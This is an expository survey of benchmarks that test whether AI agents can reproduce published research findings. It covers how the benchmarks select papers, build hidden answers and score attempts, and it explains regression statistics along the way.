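# Benchmarks that test whether AI agents can reproduce published findings

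## Reproduction benchmarks and the statistics they use

A reproduction benchmark tests whether AI agents, meaning language models that can run commands on a computer, can reproduce the results of published studies. For each study, the agent receives the data, sometimes with the original code or the text of the paper, and must arrive at the reported results. The people who run the benchmark have the answers, so they can score and compare agents. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest, uses 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Other groups have since built reproduction benchmarks for machine learning, economics, psychology, astrophysics and physics.

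One reason to build reproduction benchmarks is to measure how well AI systems do research. New research is hard to grade because nobody knows the answer yet. Reproducing a published result has a known answer but still requires reading, programming, debugging and judgement. Siegel and colleagues regard reproducing existing work as a necessary and more attainable step towards agents that do novel work. AI companies also have a safety reason to use these benchmarks. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI proposed *PaperBench* as a measure of model autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because agents that can reproduce machine learning papers unaided might also speed up AI development.

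The other reason is to find out whether agents could check the scientific literature, which people rarely do because it takes so much labor. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-Bench*, cite a project that needed 347 social scientists to reproduce 110 papers. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, cite another in which 507 analysts spent several years on 100 studies. Such checks do find errors. In one case that Hu and colleagues describe, the original code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other", and correcting this changed the main findings significantly.

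These two purposes require different papers. Measuring an agent's ability requires papers that certainly reproduce, so that every failure is the agent's, whereas testing it as an auditor requires papers that don't. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, almost entirely from results that came out identical in three manual runs, and they warn that an agent's success rate on it does not estimate how reproducible social science is. By contrast, half of the 112 papers that Hu and colleagues used have recognisable problems.

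### Rerunning, reimplementing, testing robustness and replicating

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) defines a reproduction as a study that uses the same data as the original and a replication as one that uses new data. It divides reproduction into three kinds, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to AI agents.

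Rerunning means executing the authors' own code on their own data, which is often difficult even though it should be trivial. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt on 54 macroeconomics papers in which the reproducers obtained both data and code for nine and matched the results of two. Even a successful rerun establishes rather little, because it repeats any mistakes in the code.

Reimplementing means writing the analysis afresh from the paper's description, which tests whether that description is complete enough to follow. Dreber and Johannesson call this "recreate reproducibility" and include cases where the original data set is also missing and the analyst has to rebuild it from the raw source. If the new number differs from the old one, the analyst may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out a step that the analyst could not have inferred.

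A robustness test keeps the data but deliberately makes reasonable changes to the analysis, such as using different control variables or a different rule for dropping incomplete answers. The most thorough tests cover every combination of plausible choices. A robustness test has no single correct result. Holtdirk and colleagues note that a close reproduction should be compared with the original result, whereas a robustness test should be compared with the full range of defensible reanalyses.

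Replication tests whether a finding holds beyond the original sample, using either the same design (a direct replication) or a different one (a conceptual replication). A study can pass every reproduction and still fail to replicate, because repeating the analysis on the same data also repeats any fluke in that data. The best-known case in Dreber and Johannesson's account is a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant result, and 35 of the replications found one in the same direction.

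The benchmarks' names do not reliably indicate which of these they test. Starace and colleagues speak of "replicating" papers, and Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use "replication" in the title of *ReplicationBench*, but both set reimplementation tasks. The benchmark that does concern new data is *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026), which collects 39 published claims that human teams had already tested on fresh samples. Holtdirk and colleagues gave the agent a study's original data where they could get it, and data from a later replication where they could not.

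### Agents and scaffolds

A language model only produces text, so to analyse data it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes. The scaffold executes each command in an isolated environment and returns the output or error message, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a set limit. Ye and colleagues used a simple scaffold that could run Python and shell commands, read and write files, and submit an answer. Its limit was six hours or five million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are commercial scaffolds for programming.

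A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of CORE-Bench in two scaffolds, at the same reasoning setting, and its accuracy differed by about 44 percentage points. Neither scaffold was better for every model, since Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the one where GPT-5.4 did worst. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) responded to this problem by running every model in one deliberately simple scaffold, on the grounds that an elaborate one would favour the models its designers had tuned it on.

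### The parts of a task

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 400 adults and give half of them, chosen at random, a one-page explanation of how their town sets its budget. Everyone then rates their trust in the town council on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fit a regression and report that the explanation raised trust by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.08.

To turn this into a benchmark task, a designer needs four things. The *materials* given to the agent are a data file with 400 rows and a paragraph describing the method. The *target* is the result the agent must reproduce, here the effect of the explanation on trust, which the designer has blanked out in a copy of the results table. The *hidden answer*, or ground truth, is 0.18, with a tolerance of, say, 0.01 either way. The *scorer* is a short program that checks whether the agent's number is within that tolerance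 of the hidden answer, so an agent that enters 0.25 fails.

Real benchmarks differ in all of these parts. Siegel and colleagues vary the materials to create three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the right figure in it. At the middle level, it gets a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for rebuilding the software environment. At the hardest level, it gets only the code, the data and a README file. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) supplies only an instruction and a physics paper, so the agent has to write the whole simulation itself.

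Reproduction targets range from a single number to an entire paper. For each paper in RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues fix one target value before any agent starts, such as 79.42% accuracy on a named image test. In PaperBench, the agent has to identify all of a paper's empirical contributions from the text and reproduce them. In REPRO-Bench, the target is a rating of the paper's reproducibility, from 1 (the major findings are irreproducible) to 4 (they reproduce fully).

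The source of the hidden answer can determine whether a correct agent passes. Suppose the budget study's code gives 0.18 but the journal misprinted it as 0.81. Kohler and colleagues take their answers from the published tables, so an agent that did everything right would fail (they guard against this by using papers that human reproducers have already verified). Siegel and colleagues take theirs from three manual runs of the authors' code, so the agent would pass and nobody would notice the misprint. Experts can also reproduce the paper themselves and use their own results as the answer, as Qiu and colleagues did. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark spanning fields from antenna design to robotics, also relies on expert reproductions, done with specialist simulation software. Its agents can see the values reported in the paper, but not the experts' own evidence, the tolerances or the marking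 scheme.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) groups the possible checks for scoring an attempt into three kinds: whether the output matches, whether the code repository runs, and whether the attempt satisfies a rubric. A rubric is a list or tree of requirements, often weighted, and a second language model usually marks the attempt against it. An agent that set up the budget regression correctly but misread one column would get partial credit under a rubric and none under a plain numerical match. Kohler and colleagues nonetheless use a program to compare numbers, because they consider language models poorly validated as graders.

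### Reading a regression result

Regression results make up much of what agents have to reproduce in the social sciences. The 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used contain 5,149 coefficients in their tables, most of them with a standard error beside them. The budget study has one, and it comes from fitting this equation to the 400 answers:

trust = *a* + *b* × treated + error

"Treated" is 1 for people who read the explanation and 0 for the others. The fitted *a* is the average trust among those who did not read it. The fitted *b* is the **coefficient**, the difference in average trust between the two groups, which is 0.18. The researchers estimate two quantities from 400 observations, which leaves 398 **degrees of freedom** for judging how noisy the data are.

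The **standard error**, 0.08, estimates how much the coefficient would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new samples of 400 people. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives the **t-statistic**, 0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25, which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero.

The **p-value** turns that distance into a probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the model were correct, including the hypothesis under test, which is usually the null hypothesis of no effect. For a t-statistic of 2.25 with 398 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.025. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

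The calculation assumes that the explanation has no effect, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that this assumption is true. It also assumes that the researchers chose this analysis for some reason other than its small p-value, which readers usually cannot know.

The **95% confidence interval** is the range of effect sizes that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. It extends about 1.97 standard errors on either side of the coefficient, from 0.02 to 0.34. If researchers computed many such intervals in valid applications, 95% would contain the true effect. This percentage describes the procedure and doesn't mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate this certainty.

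A **standardised effect size** removes the units, so that an effect of 0.18 points on a trust scale can be compared with an effect in dollars or test marks. The most common, **Cohen's d**, divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers within the groups. With 200 people in each group, a standard error of 0.08 implies a standard deviation of about 0.8, so d = 0.18 / 0.8, or about 0.23. Holtdirk and colleagues score all their studies on this scale, though many papers don't report d, so someone has to convert it from other statistics.

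Standard errors and confidence intervals describe how estimates vary between samples, but a reproduction reuses the original sample. Suppose a paper reports a coefficient of 0.18, with a standard error of 0.08, from a regression on 400 people. An agent that runs the same regression on the same data should also get 0.18. An answer of 0.30 would be wrong even though it lies inside the 95% confidence interval, whereas it would be unremarkable in a replication with 400 new people. Scoring by the 0.05 significance threshold causes a different problem. If an agent wrongly drops a few participants and gets 0.15 with the same standard error, its coefficient is off by less than half a standard error, but the p-value rises to about 0.06 and the result is no longer significant. A scorer that checks only significance would fail this attempt, while one that compares coefficients might accept it.

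### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Date | Field | Materials given | Source of the ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues | Sept 2024 | Computer science, social science, medicine | Code and data, with three levels of help | Three manual runs of the authors' code |
| PaperBench, Starace and colleagues | Apr 2025 | Machine learning | Paper and clarifications; authors' code barred | Rubrics written with the papers' authors |
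| REPRO-Bench, Hu and colleagues | July 2025 | Social science | Paper, code, data, list of findings | Scores from 1 to 4, taken from human reproduction reports |
| ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues | Oct 2025 | Astrophysics | Paper with results masked, data | Published numbers, with tolerances from the authors |
| ReplicatorBench, Nguyen and colleagues | Feb 2026 | Social and behavioural science | Paper, claim, new data; code in the easier setting | Human replication reports |
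| PRBench, Qiu and colleagues | Mar 2026 | Physics | Paper and instruction | Experts' own reproductions, checked against the paper |
| Kohler and colleagues | Apr 2026 | Economics, political science | Extracted methods description, data, blank tables | Published table cells |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench, Alizadeh and colleagues | June 2026 | Political science, sociology, psychology, communication | Anonymised code and data | Published results that three manual runs matched |
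| Holtdirk and colleagues | June 2026 | Psychology, economics, political science | Claim, data, and all or part of the paper | Published effect size and conclusion |
| RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues | Sept 2026 | Machine learning | Paper and whatever its authors released | One published value per paper |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Oct 2026 | Twelve areas of science and engineering | Paper, task specification, specialist software | Hidden rubric and experts' reference runs |

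## Choosing papers and checking that they can be reproduced

A benchmark designer has to know that a paper can be reproduced before counting an agent's failure against it. Checking this can take a few hours of skilled work for an ordinary published paper, which Siegel and colleagues judged impractical for about a hundred papers from different fields. They write that a benchmark's tasks should be realistically hard, but that building the benchmark has to be much easier than solving it. Designers have therefore looked for papers that someone else had already reproduced, or have skipped the check and accepted that some failures will be hard to explain.

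### Papers whose code already runs

CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a website where authors deposit "capsules" that package code and data with the software environment they need. Siegel and colleagues used ten criteria to narrow the site's 5,090 capsules to 90. Among other criteria, a capsule had to belong to a publicly accessible paper in one of the benchmark's three fields and have code in Python or R. It also needed a README file, because most real replication packages have one. To keep costs down, they required the code to finish in under 45 minutes on Code Ocean's hardware and the capsule to be smaller than 10 GB.

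The remaining criteria made the tasks easier to write and mark. The analysis had to start with a fairly simple command, the figures, tables or files in the output had to be labelled, and the results had to vary little from run to run. Finally, the team had to reproduce the results on its own machines.

Each criterion has a sensible reason, but together they remove much of what makes reproduction hard. They exclude papers whose analyses take three days to run or whose results are scattered through unlabelled logs. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that many real papers would fail these criteria, and say they wanted a benchmark on which high accuracy was attainable. A high score on CORE-Bench therefore means that an agent can rerun small, well-packaged analyses. Some problems still got past the checks, and Nadgir and colleagues later had to correct some of the tasks.

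Only 28 of the 90 papers are in social science, and Alizadeh and colleagues wanted more social science papers, from less tidy sources. They searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, for 13 topics such as polarisation, misinformation and inequality, and kept the top 25 results for each. They looked mainly in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and affiliated journals, which are more likely to require authors to share data and code. A GPT model screened the full texts for statements that data and code were available. The researchers then reviewed the remaining papers by hand and dropped those with too little data, no analysis code, or code in a language other than R, Python or Stata. Last, they ran the code and kept the 54 papers for which it generated at least two figures or tables from the main text.

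The three manual runs then served as a second filter, which removed individual results that differed between runs. One discarded result came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. Another, an F-statistic (a measure used to compare groups), came out as 3.73 twice and 3.74 once, a difference that a scorer with a small tolerance would have accepted. Requiring exact agreement makes the answer key very clean, but it tends to exclude results from methods that use random simulation. A coefficient from a Bayesian model, for instance, was discarded because it varied between 0.40 and 0.43.

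Alizadeh and colleagues removed anything that identified the paper but otherwise left the packages unchanged. They did not fix file paths that worked only on the original author's computer or add missing lists of required software. A package that passed the filter therefore had code that a person could get to work, perhaps after some repairs. These packaging problems seem to affect some agents more than others. Codex completed 76.5% of the tasks on the social science part of CORE-Bench, with identifying details removed, and 62.1% on SocSci-Repro-Bench. Claude Code completed 88.9% and 93.4%, respectively. The gap between the two agents was about 12 percentage points on the tidy CORE-Bench capsules and 31 on the messier SocSci-Repro-Bench packages. The tasks also differ, so packaging may not be the whole explanation, but Codex's failures on SocSci-Repro-Bench often involved problems such as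 missing R packages and fixed file paths.

### Papers that other researchers have checked

Kohler and colleagues avoided most of this work by using papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible. The Institute organises large numbers of researchers to check published social science, and despite its name, much of its work is reproduction and robustness testing.

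According to its director, the economist Abel Brodeur (2024), the Institute picks empirical studies from selected leading journals and checks whether the data and code are available and who can access them. It then reproduces the results, unless the journal's data editor, who checks replication packages, has already done so. Outside researchers then take over. An editorial board may invite them by email, as a journal invites referees, based on their knowledge of the literature and the data. Others join "Replication Games", events where teams of three to five doctoral students, faculty and researchers each work on one paper, which they receive three weeks beforehand. Brodeur explains elsewhere that because the Institute has already established that the code runs, these researchers can concentrate on testing how sensitive the results are or on rebuilding them from the raw data.

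The check also includes correspondence with the original authors and ends with a detailed report and a classification. From the papers in the top class, Kohler and colleagues kept those with at least some usable data and with tables that their software could extract. That left 48 papers, 29 in economics and 19 in political science. The original analyses average 5,599 lines of code, mostly in Stata or R and never in Python, which the agents had to use.

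The Institute's verdict is better suited to CORE-Bench's tasks than to the reimplementation that Kohler and colleagues set, because it shows that the original code produces the published numbers, but not that the paper's text is complete enough to follow without that code. The filter therefore rules out an unobtainable published number as the reason an agent failed, but the fault could still lie with either the agent or the paper's description.

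Holtdirk and colleagues used a different source of human work, the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) project. SCORE began with a sample of more than 3,000 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in the social and behavioural sciences. The sample was stratified, meaning that it was deliberately spread across groups. SCORE researchers identified the papers' claims, and independent teams then evaluated many of those claims. Some teams reanalysed the original data, while others collected new data to see whether the finding held.

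Holtdirk and colleagues needed studies with a central claim tied to a reported statistic that they could convert to Cohen's *d*. Only 251 studies from the 3,000 papers met that requirement. They dropped 57 of these because the repositories held no data, 7 because the record did not contain enough information for the conversion, 4 because the data were private, 2 because they had no claim with a direction, and 1 because its effect was so large that it looked like a data error. This left 180 studies.

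None of these steps requires the published result to be reproducible. If the agent's effect size differs from the paper's, the agent may have made a mistake, the paper may be wrong, or the claim may allow several reasonable analyses. Using replication data for some studies also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.05 of the original *d* in 24% of the studies for which it produced an estimate. In the subset that human analysts had also reanalysed, the figure was 40%. Holtdirk and colleagues attribute the difference to most studies in that subset having their original data.

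Those human reanalyses come from the project with 507 analysts, published as *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). For one claim in each study, at least five researchers independently analysed the original data, and other researchers judged whether their statistics were appropriate. The analysts could choose their own methods, so the project tested robustness rather than close reproduction.

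### How often published results reproduce

Miske and colleagues published SCORE's reproducibility results in *Nature* in 2026. According to Rediff's *Landmark Study Assesses Reproducibility in Social and Behavioural Science Research* (2026), the researchers drew 600 papers at random from 62 journals, had data sets for 182, and assessed 143. They rated 53.6% of the 143 as precisely reproducible and 73.5% as at least approximately reproducible.

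About 77 of SCORE's 600 papers (13%) earned the "precise" rating. The figure is low more because of missing data than wrong numbers, since most of the other papers couldn't be tested. Claude Code gets 93% of the tasks right on SocSci-Repro-Bench, but it would have had nothing to analyse for about seven in ten of SCORE's papers.

Newer papers in leading journals do much better. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Institute for Replication, found that more than 85% of the published claims in 110 papers were computationally reproducible. The papers appeared in 2022 and 2023 in journals that require authors to share their materials, and most of those journals also employ a data editor. In the robustness checks, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction,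 and the median effect was 99% of its published size.

The journals' policies probably account for some of the difference between 85% and 54%, since data editors are there to catch these failures. But the comparison can't show how much, because the two projects cover different fields and years, and one counts claims while the other counts papers.

Siegel and colleagues collected earlier surveys in which some papers failed to reproduce even though their data and code were available. The failures ranged from 3 of 17 papers in a medical survey to 39 of 41 in a geoscience one. An economics survey found 128 failures among 203 papers, and in a 2022 challenge for machine learning researchers, 10 of 28 papers were not completely reproducible. The surveys used different standards, so their results can't be used to rank the fields, but they suggest that a sample of papers that all reproduce is unusual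 in almost any field.

### Papers as their authors released them

Salunkhe and colleagues object that a benchmark built only from papers with working code cannot measure how well agents do on papers without it. They therefore let the difficulty of each RECLAIM task depend on what the paper's authors had released.

They started from 3,414 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and took a sample of 1,000. A language model read each paper and its supplementary files, identified the central claim, and tested whether the code, data and trained model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were really available. A link in the paper was not enough. If the model could not open the material, or met a paywall, sign-up form or permission request, the material counted as unavailable. The model completed this process for 687 papers. Removing those with no experiments and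 those with blocked materials left 620, which fall into three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent must do | Share of the 687 papers | Papers in RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the released model | 33% | 34 |
| Retrain | Code and data, no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% | 33 |
| Reimplement | No code, though the data are public | Write the method from the paper | 13% | 33 |

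Next the team chose 200 papers for a human audit, taking equal numbers from each tier and, within each computing band, starting with the papers that needed the least computation. Auditors opened the evidence for every availability decision and replaced papers whose materials were inaccessible or that relied on paid commercial models. No paper in the final 100 needs more than 96 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. Applying this limit took some guesswork, because only 20 of the 100 papers stated their computing needs clearly enough for the team to use the figure directly.

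Making the tiers equal in size allows them to be compared, as intended, but distorts the average success rate. A proportional sample of 100 would have contained only about a dozen Reimplement papers. Salunkhe and colleagues publish each tier's share of the conference's papers so that readers can correct for this. The strongest agent they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 papers in the Run tier, 9 in Retrain and 4 in Reimplement, or 27% of the 100. Weighting its success rate in each tier by these shares raises the figure to about 30%.

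This correction does not account for cost. Scores fell as papers became more expensive to run, and in the most expensive band the four agents together reproduced 1 paper in 48 attempts. A benchmark that admits cheap papers first and never admits the most expensive ones probably overstates how well agents can reproduce findings.

Human auditors confirmed that the materials existed, but nobody reproduced the results. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of these misses came from mistakes by the agent and how many from random variation, different hardware or an error in the paper. To find out, people would have to reproduce the papers themselves, and the benchmark's design avoids that work.

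### Reproducible papers only, or a mixture

Designers who want to measure an agent's ability favour reproducible papers, because a wrong answer is then normally the agent's error. REPRO-Bench deliberately includes weak papers, and Alizadeh and colleagues criticise it for failing to separate the quality of the replication package from the agent's ability to run it. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include irreproducible papers in CORE-Bench, because it tests only whether an agent can run the code.

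An agent tested only on papers that reproduce never has to report a failed reproduction. If the question were whether a paper reproduces, an agent that always answered yes would get full marks. Someone who wants to use an agent to check journal submissions needs to know what it does when the code contradicts the paper, and a sample without such papers provides no evidence of that. Alizadeh and colleagues partly address this with ten tasks for which the data are unavailable and the correct answer is "No Data". These tasks are useful, but noticing a missing file is much easier than noticing a miscoded variable.

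Mixed samples are difficult because someone has to decide which papers are bad. Hu and colleagues took REPRO-Bench's verdicts from human reports, and human reproducers make mistakes too. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) had 85 teams reproduce the same study of immigration and policy preferences, randomly assigning each team either the original code or only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code matched the original's sign and significance 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. If a benchmark had relied on a single team that failed to match the result, it would have recorded a failed reproduction and marked a correct agent wrong.

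The proportion of irreproducible papers also affects how many of an agent's flags are correct. Suppose an agent flags 90% of irreproducible papers and wrongly flags 10% of reproducible ones. If 46% of papers are irreproducible, roughly the share that fell short of SCORE's "precise" rating, about 89% of its flags are correct. If only 15% are irreproducible, as in the Institute for Replication's newer sample, the figure for the same agent drops to 61%. Half the papers in REPRO-Bench are irreproducible, so the share of correct flags measured there would be too optimistic for a journal that already checks its authors' code.

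Designers can include both kinds of paper with little loss if they report the scores separately, as Alizadeh and colleagues do for their ten impossible tasks. A single average would be hard to interpret, because an agent could raise it either by reproducing more results or by reporting more often that a result can't be reproduced.

### Rebuilding the benchmark from new papers

A fixed list of papers becomes a less reliable test over time, because public papers and their code can enter the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and it means an agent may succeed because it remembers a fix or a number. Siegel and colleagues point out that CORE-Bench can add new capsules as authors deposit them. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM to be rebuilt each year from the latest machine learning conferences. For RECLAIM, a language model first reads hundreds of papers, and people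 audit only the pool selected from them, so a new edition should take much less labor than the first edition of a hand-built benchmark.

New papers help only if they are newer than the model's training data, and a yearly schedule does not guarantee this. All four models in RECLAIM's first test were released after the papers and may have been trained on the authors' code. This risk is lower in the Reimplement tier, where there was no released code.

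The newest papers are also harder to check, because outside researchers have not yet reproduced them. To test for contamination, Kohler and colleagues took ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before August 2025, when the training data of their main models ended, and five published after. The Institute for Replication had not verified any of the ten, so the team relied on the journal's data editors, who run each replication package and confirm that its output matches the paper.

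Changing the papers every year also makes progress harder to follow. If scores rise from one edition to the next, the agents may have improved or the new papers may be easier, perhaps because more authors released their weights. Keeping the tiers separate removes some of that ambiguity. Running an older agent on the new edition would remove more, if its developer still makes it available.

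## Deciding which results the agent must reproduce

A social science paper can easily report several hundred numbers in its tables, besides the results in its figures and text. If a benchmark designer makes all of them targets, there is no need to judge which ones matter, but most of the score comes from minor numbers. Picking one or a few lets the designer focus on the paper's main findings, but a poor choice may decide the agent's score for the whole paper.

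### Every number in the tables

Kohler and colleagues took the numbers from every table in the journal version of each paper, leaving out online appendices. The 48 papers have 222 tables with 14,214 cells, an average of 296 cells per paper and a range of 20 to 1,433. About a third of the cells are regression coefficients. The rest include 4,253 standard errors, 1,701 counts of observations, 779 p-values and 590 values of R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in the outcome a regression accounts for. About 8% of the tables dropped out of the analysis because the software could not extract them properly.

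This rule prevents the designer from favouring results that agents find easy. Software can also list the targets, so adding new papers takes little work. The minor numbers help diagnose errors. If an agent's count of observations matches the paper's but its coefficient does not, the agent probably used the right sample and the wrong model.

The drawback is that the cells in a table are not independent tests. An agent that wrongly drops 30 participants at the start may get every later number slightly wrong, and a scorer will count that one mistake hundreds of times. A plain average also gives a count of observations the same weight as the effect the paper is about.

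### One focal claim per paper

Holtdirk and colleagues went to the other extreme and chose one claim to stand for each paper. Starting from the claims that SCORE had identified, trained social and behavioural scientists wrote each one as a short sentence that had to meet four conditions:

- A reader can understand it without the paper.
- It contains one empirical relationship, with a clear direction.
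- It corresponds to a result from a hypothesis test.
- It describes concepts instead of statistics.

For the invented budget study, "Explaining the town's budget to residents increases their trust in the town council" would meet all four criteria. "The explanation affects trust and turnout" would not, because it combines two relationships and gives no direction for either. "The coefficient on *treated* in column 3 is positive" gives a direction, but someone who hasn't seen the table can't understand it.

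SCORE's wording was often closer to this last example, with model specifications and terms peculiar to the paper. The annotators replaced it because they wanted to state the relationship the study had tested without prescribing the statistical method. An agent given a claim that lists the control variables already knows how to do much of the analysis. This was a particular concern because Holtdirk and colleagues also tested agents that had only the abstract, and a detailed claim would have restored some of the missing information. Their annotation protocol came from the project with 507 human analysts, and they reused that project's claims for the studies the two had in common.

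Plain wording makes the target less exact. "Trust" might mean one survey question or the average of five, and the claim does not specify which participants or control variables to include. In the studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the paper's conclusion 95% of the time but came close to its effect size only 40% of the time. Holtdirk and colleagues think ambiguous claims may account for part of the gap.

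Testing only one claim per paper also provides little data. If an agent succeeds on 50 of 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends about 10 percentage points either way, so two agents have to differ a lot before a designer can rank them. The conditions also exclude some papers, such as a study whose main finding is that a policy had no effect, because it has no direction to report.

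### The cheapest experiment that supports the claim

In machine learning, a paper's main result may take too much computing to reproduce. Authors usually emphasise their largest model or their full set of tests, which could take weeks to run. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore look for the experiment that needs the least computing but still establishes the paper's central claim. They call this experiment and its reported value the *match target*.

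One of their papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text. It tunes a model's prompt by running the model repeatedly and comparing the results, which avoids the usual, more demanding step of calculating gradients. The agent must match the paper's 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a standard set of satellite images in ten classes, using one particular version of the CLIP model and 16 training images per class. Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that this takes about four minutes on an H100 processor.

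The record for each target contains the experiment's configuration, the metric, the reported value, the data it applies to, and the type of result that counts as a match. The agent sees everything except the configuration, which it has to work out from the paper. Finding the right experiment therefore remains somewhat difficult, and running the wrong one was the main failure in 46 of the 400 attempts.

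For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent has to match a particular number, as with SharpZO. For 21 it has to beat a stated baseline, and for 14 it has to clear a threshold. The last two requirements are looser. If a paper reports 80% against a baseline of 70%, an agent that gets 71% beats the baseline but reproduces only one of the ten points of improvement.

An experiment that takes few resources to run may also support less than the paper claims. The SharpZO paper's central claim is that its method improves on others, but an agent can reach 79.42% without running any competing method. Success on one small data set also doesn't show that the method works on the others. Salunkhe and colleagues accept these limits so that other groups have the resources to run the benchmark.

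### A few questions about the main findings

Alizadeh and colleagues wrote between two and seven questions about the main findings of each paper, 221 in all. The agent runs each paper's code and uses the output to answer the questions.

| Type of question | Number | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 89 | A number, such as a standardised coefficient to three decimal places |
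| Plot interpretation | 87 | A fact from a figure, such as which measure has the highest coefficient |
| Yes or no | 29 | Whether, for example, an effect is significant at the 0.05 level |
| No data | 10 | "No Data", because the package lacks what the analysis needs |
| Plot reading | 6 | A simple feature of a figure, such as the label on an axis |

Questions can test what a list of table cells cannot, such as whether the agent notices missing data. One paper on cheating in online surveys used a German sample and an American one, but only the German data was released. Alizadeh and colleagues ask what proportion of respondents cheated in each country, and the correct answers are 0.236 for Germany and "No Data" for the United States.

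The format also makes some answers easy to guess. An agent that guesses has an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and it can pick the highest of four coefficients while getting all four values wrong. Naming an axis shows little more than that the code produced a figure. Matching the 89 point estimates is much stronger evidence of a reproduction than answering the other types of question, so a single accuracy score for all 221 questions partly hides the difference between precise matches and easy ones.

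### Findings stated in the abstract

Another way to limit the targets is to use only the findings in the paper's abstract. Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* for five Alzheimer's disease studies that used data from the same American research centres. They reasoned that an abstract contains a study's most important findings and that reproducing every result in the full text would take too much work.

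The researchers split each abstract into separate assertions. One abstract gave a median age of 74–75 for white, African American and Hispanic patients, and added that the last two groups were more likely to be female and single. That became seven targets: three median ages and four true-or-false statements. The researchers left out patient counts because their copy of the data was newer than the one the studies used. The five abstracts produced 35 targets in total.

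Taking findings from abstracts is a problem because abstracts often state them without numbers. By a count of the results that Dobbins and colleagues list, agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched all 22 true-or-false findings but only 3 of the 13 numerical ones. All 22 statements were true in the original studies, so an agent that always answered "true" would have matched them too. The agents had also been given the abstracts, which contained the answers.

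In one of the five studies, 71.6% of white participants and 57.9% of Black participants met a set of criteria for mild cognitive impairment. The agents got 48.9% and 41.3%. Both numbers are far off, but the agents still matched the finding that white participants were more likely to meet the criteria. The agents had used six cognitive tests instead of the study's twelve, and they had not adjusted the scores for demographic differences. Dobbins and colleagues warn that such a match may not mean that the agents reproduced the study.

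A designer could still use the abstract to choose the findings, but take the corresponding numbers from the results section. The claim "more likely to be single" would then become a difference in percentage points or an odds ratio. Someone has to find the right number in the paper, but this prevents an agent from getting credit for matching only the direction of the effect.

### Tasks written by the papers' authors

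Authors know which results their paper depends on and which come from routine steps. For the astrophysics benchmark ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues invited researchers to submit papers and kept only those with an author willing to collaborate closely. One of each paper's authors wrote most of its tasks. The benchmark has 111 tasks from 20 papers.

The tasks for a paper must cover its core contributions, so that an agent that completes every task has reproduced the paper's results. Each answer must be a number or a set of numbers that a program can check. If the result is an estimate with an interval, the agent often has to supply both. The designers also record which tasks depend on earlier ones.

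Each task has a difficulty rating from 1 to 9, based on how long it would take an expert who was not an author. A rating of 1 means a few minutes and 9 means several weeks. Ye and colleagues included easier tasks so that an agent could get partial credit, and 72 of the 111 tasks are rated 4 or lower.

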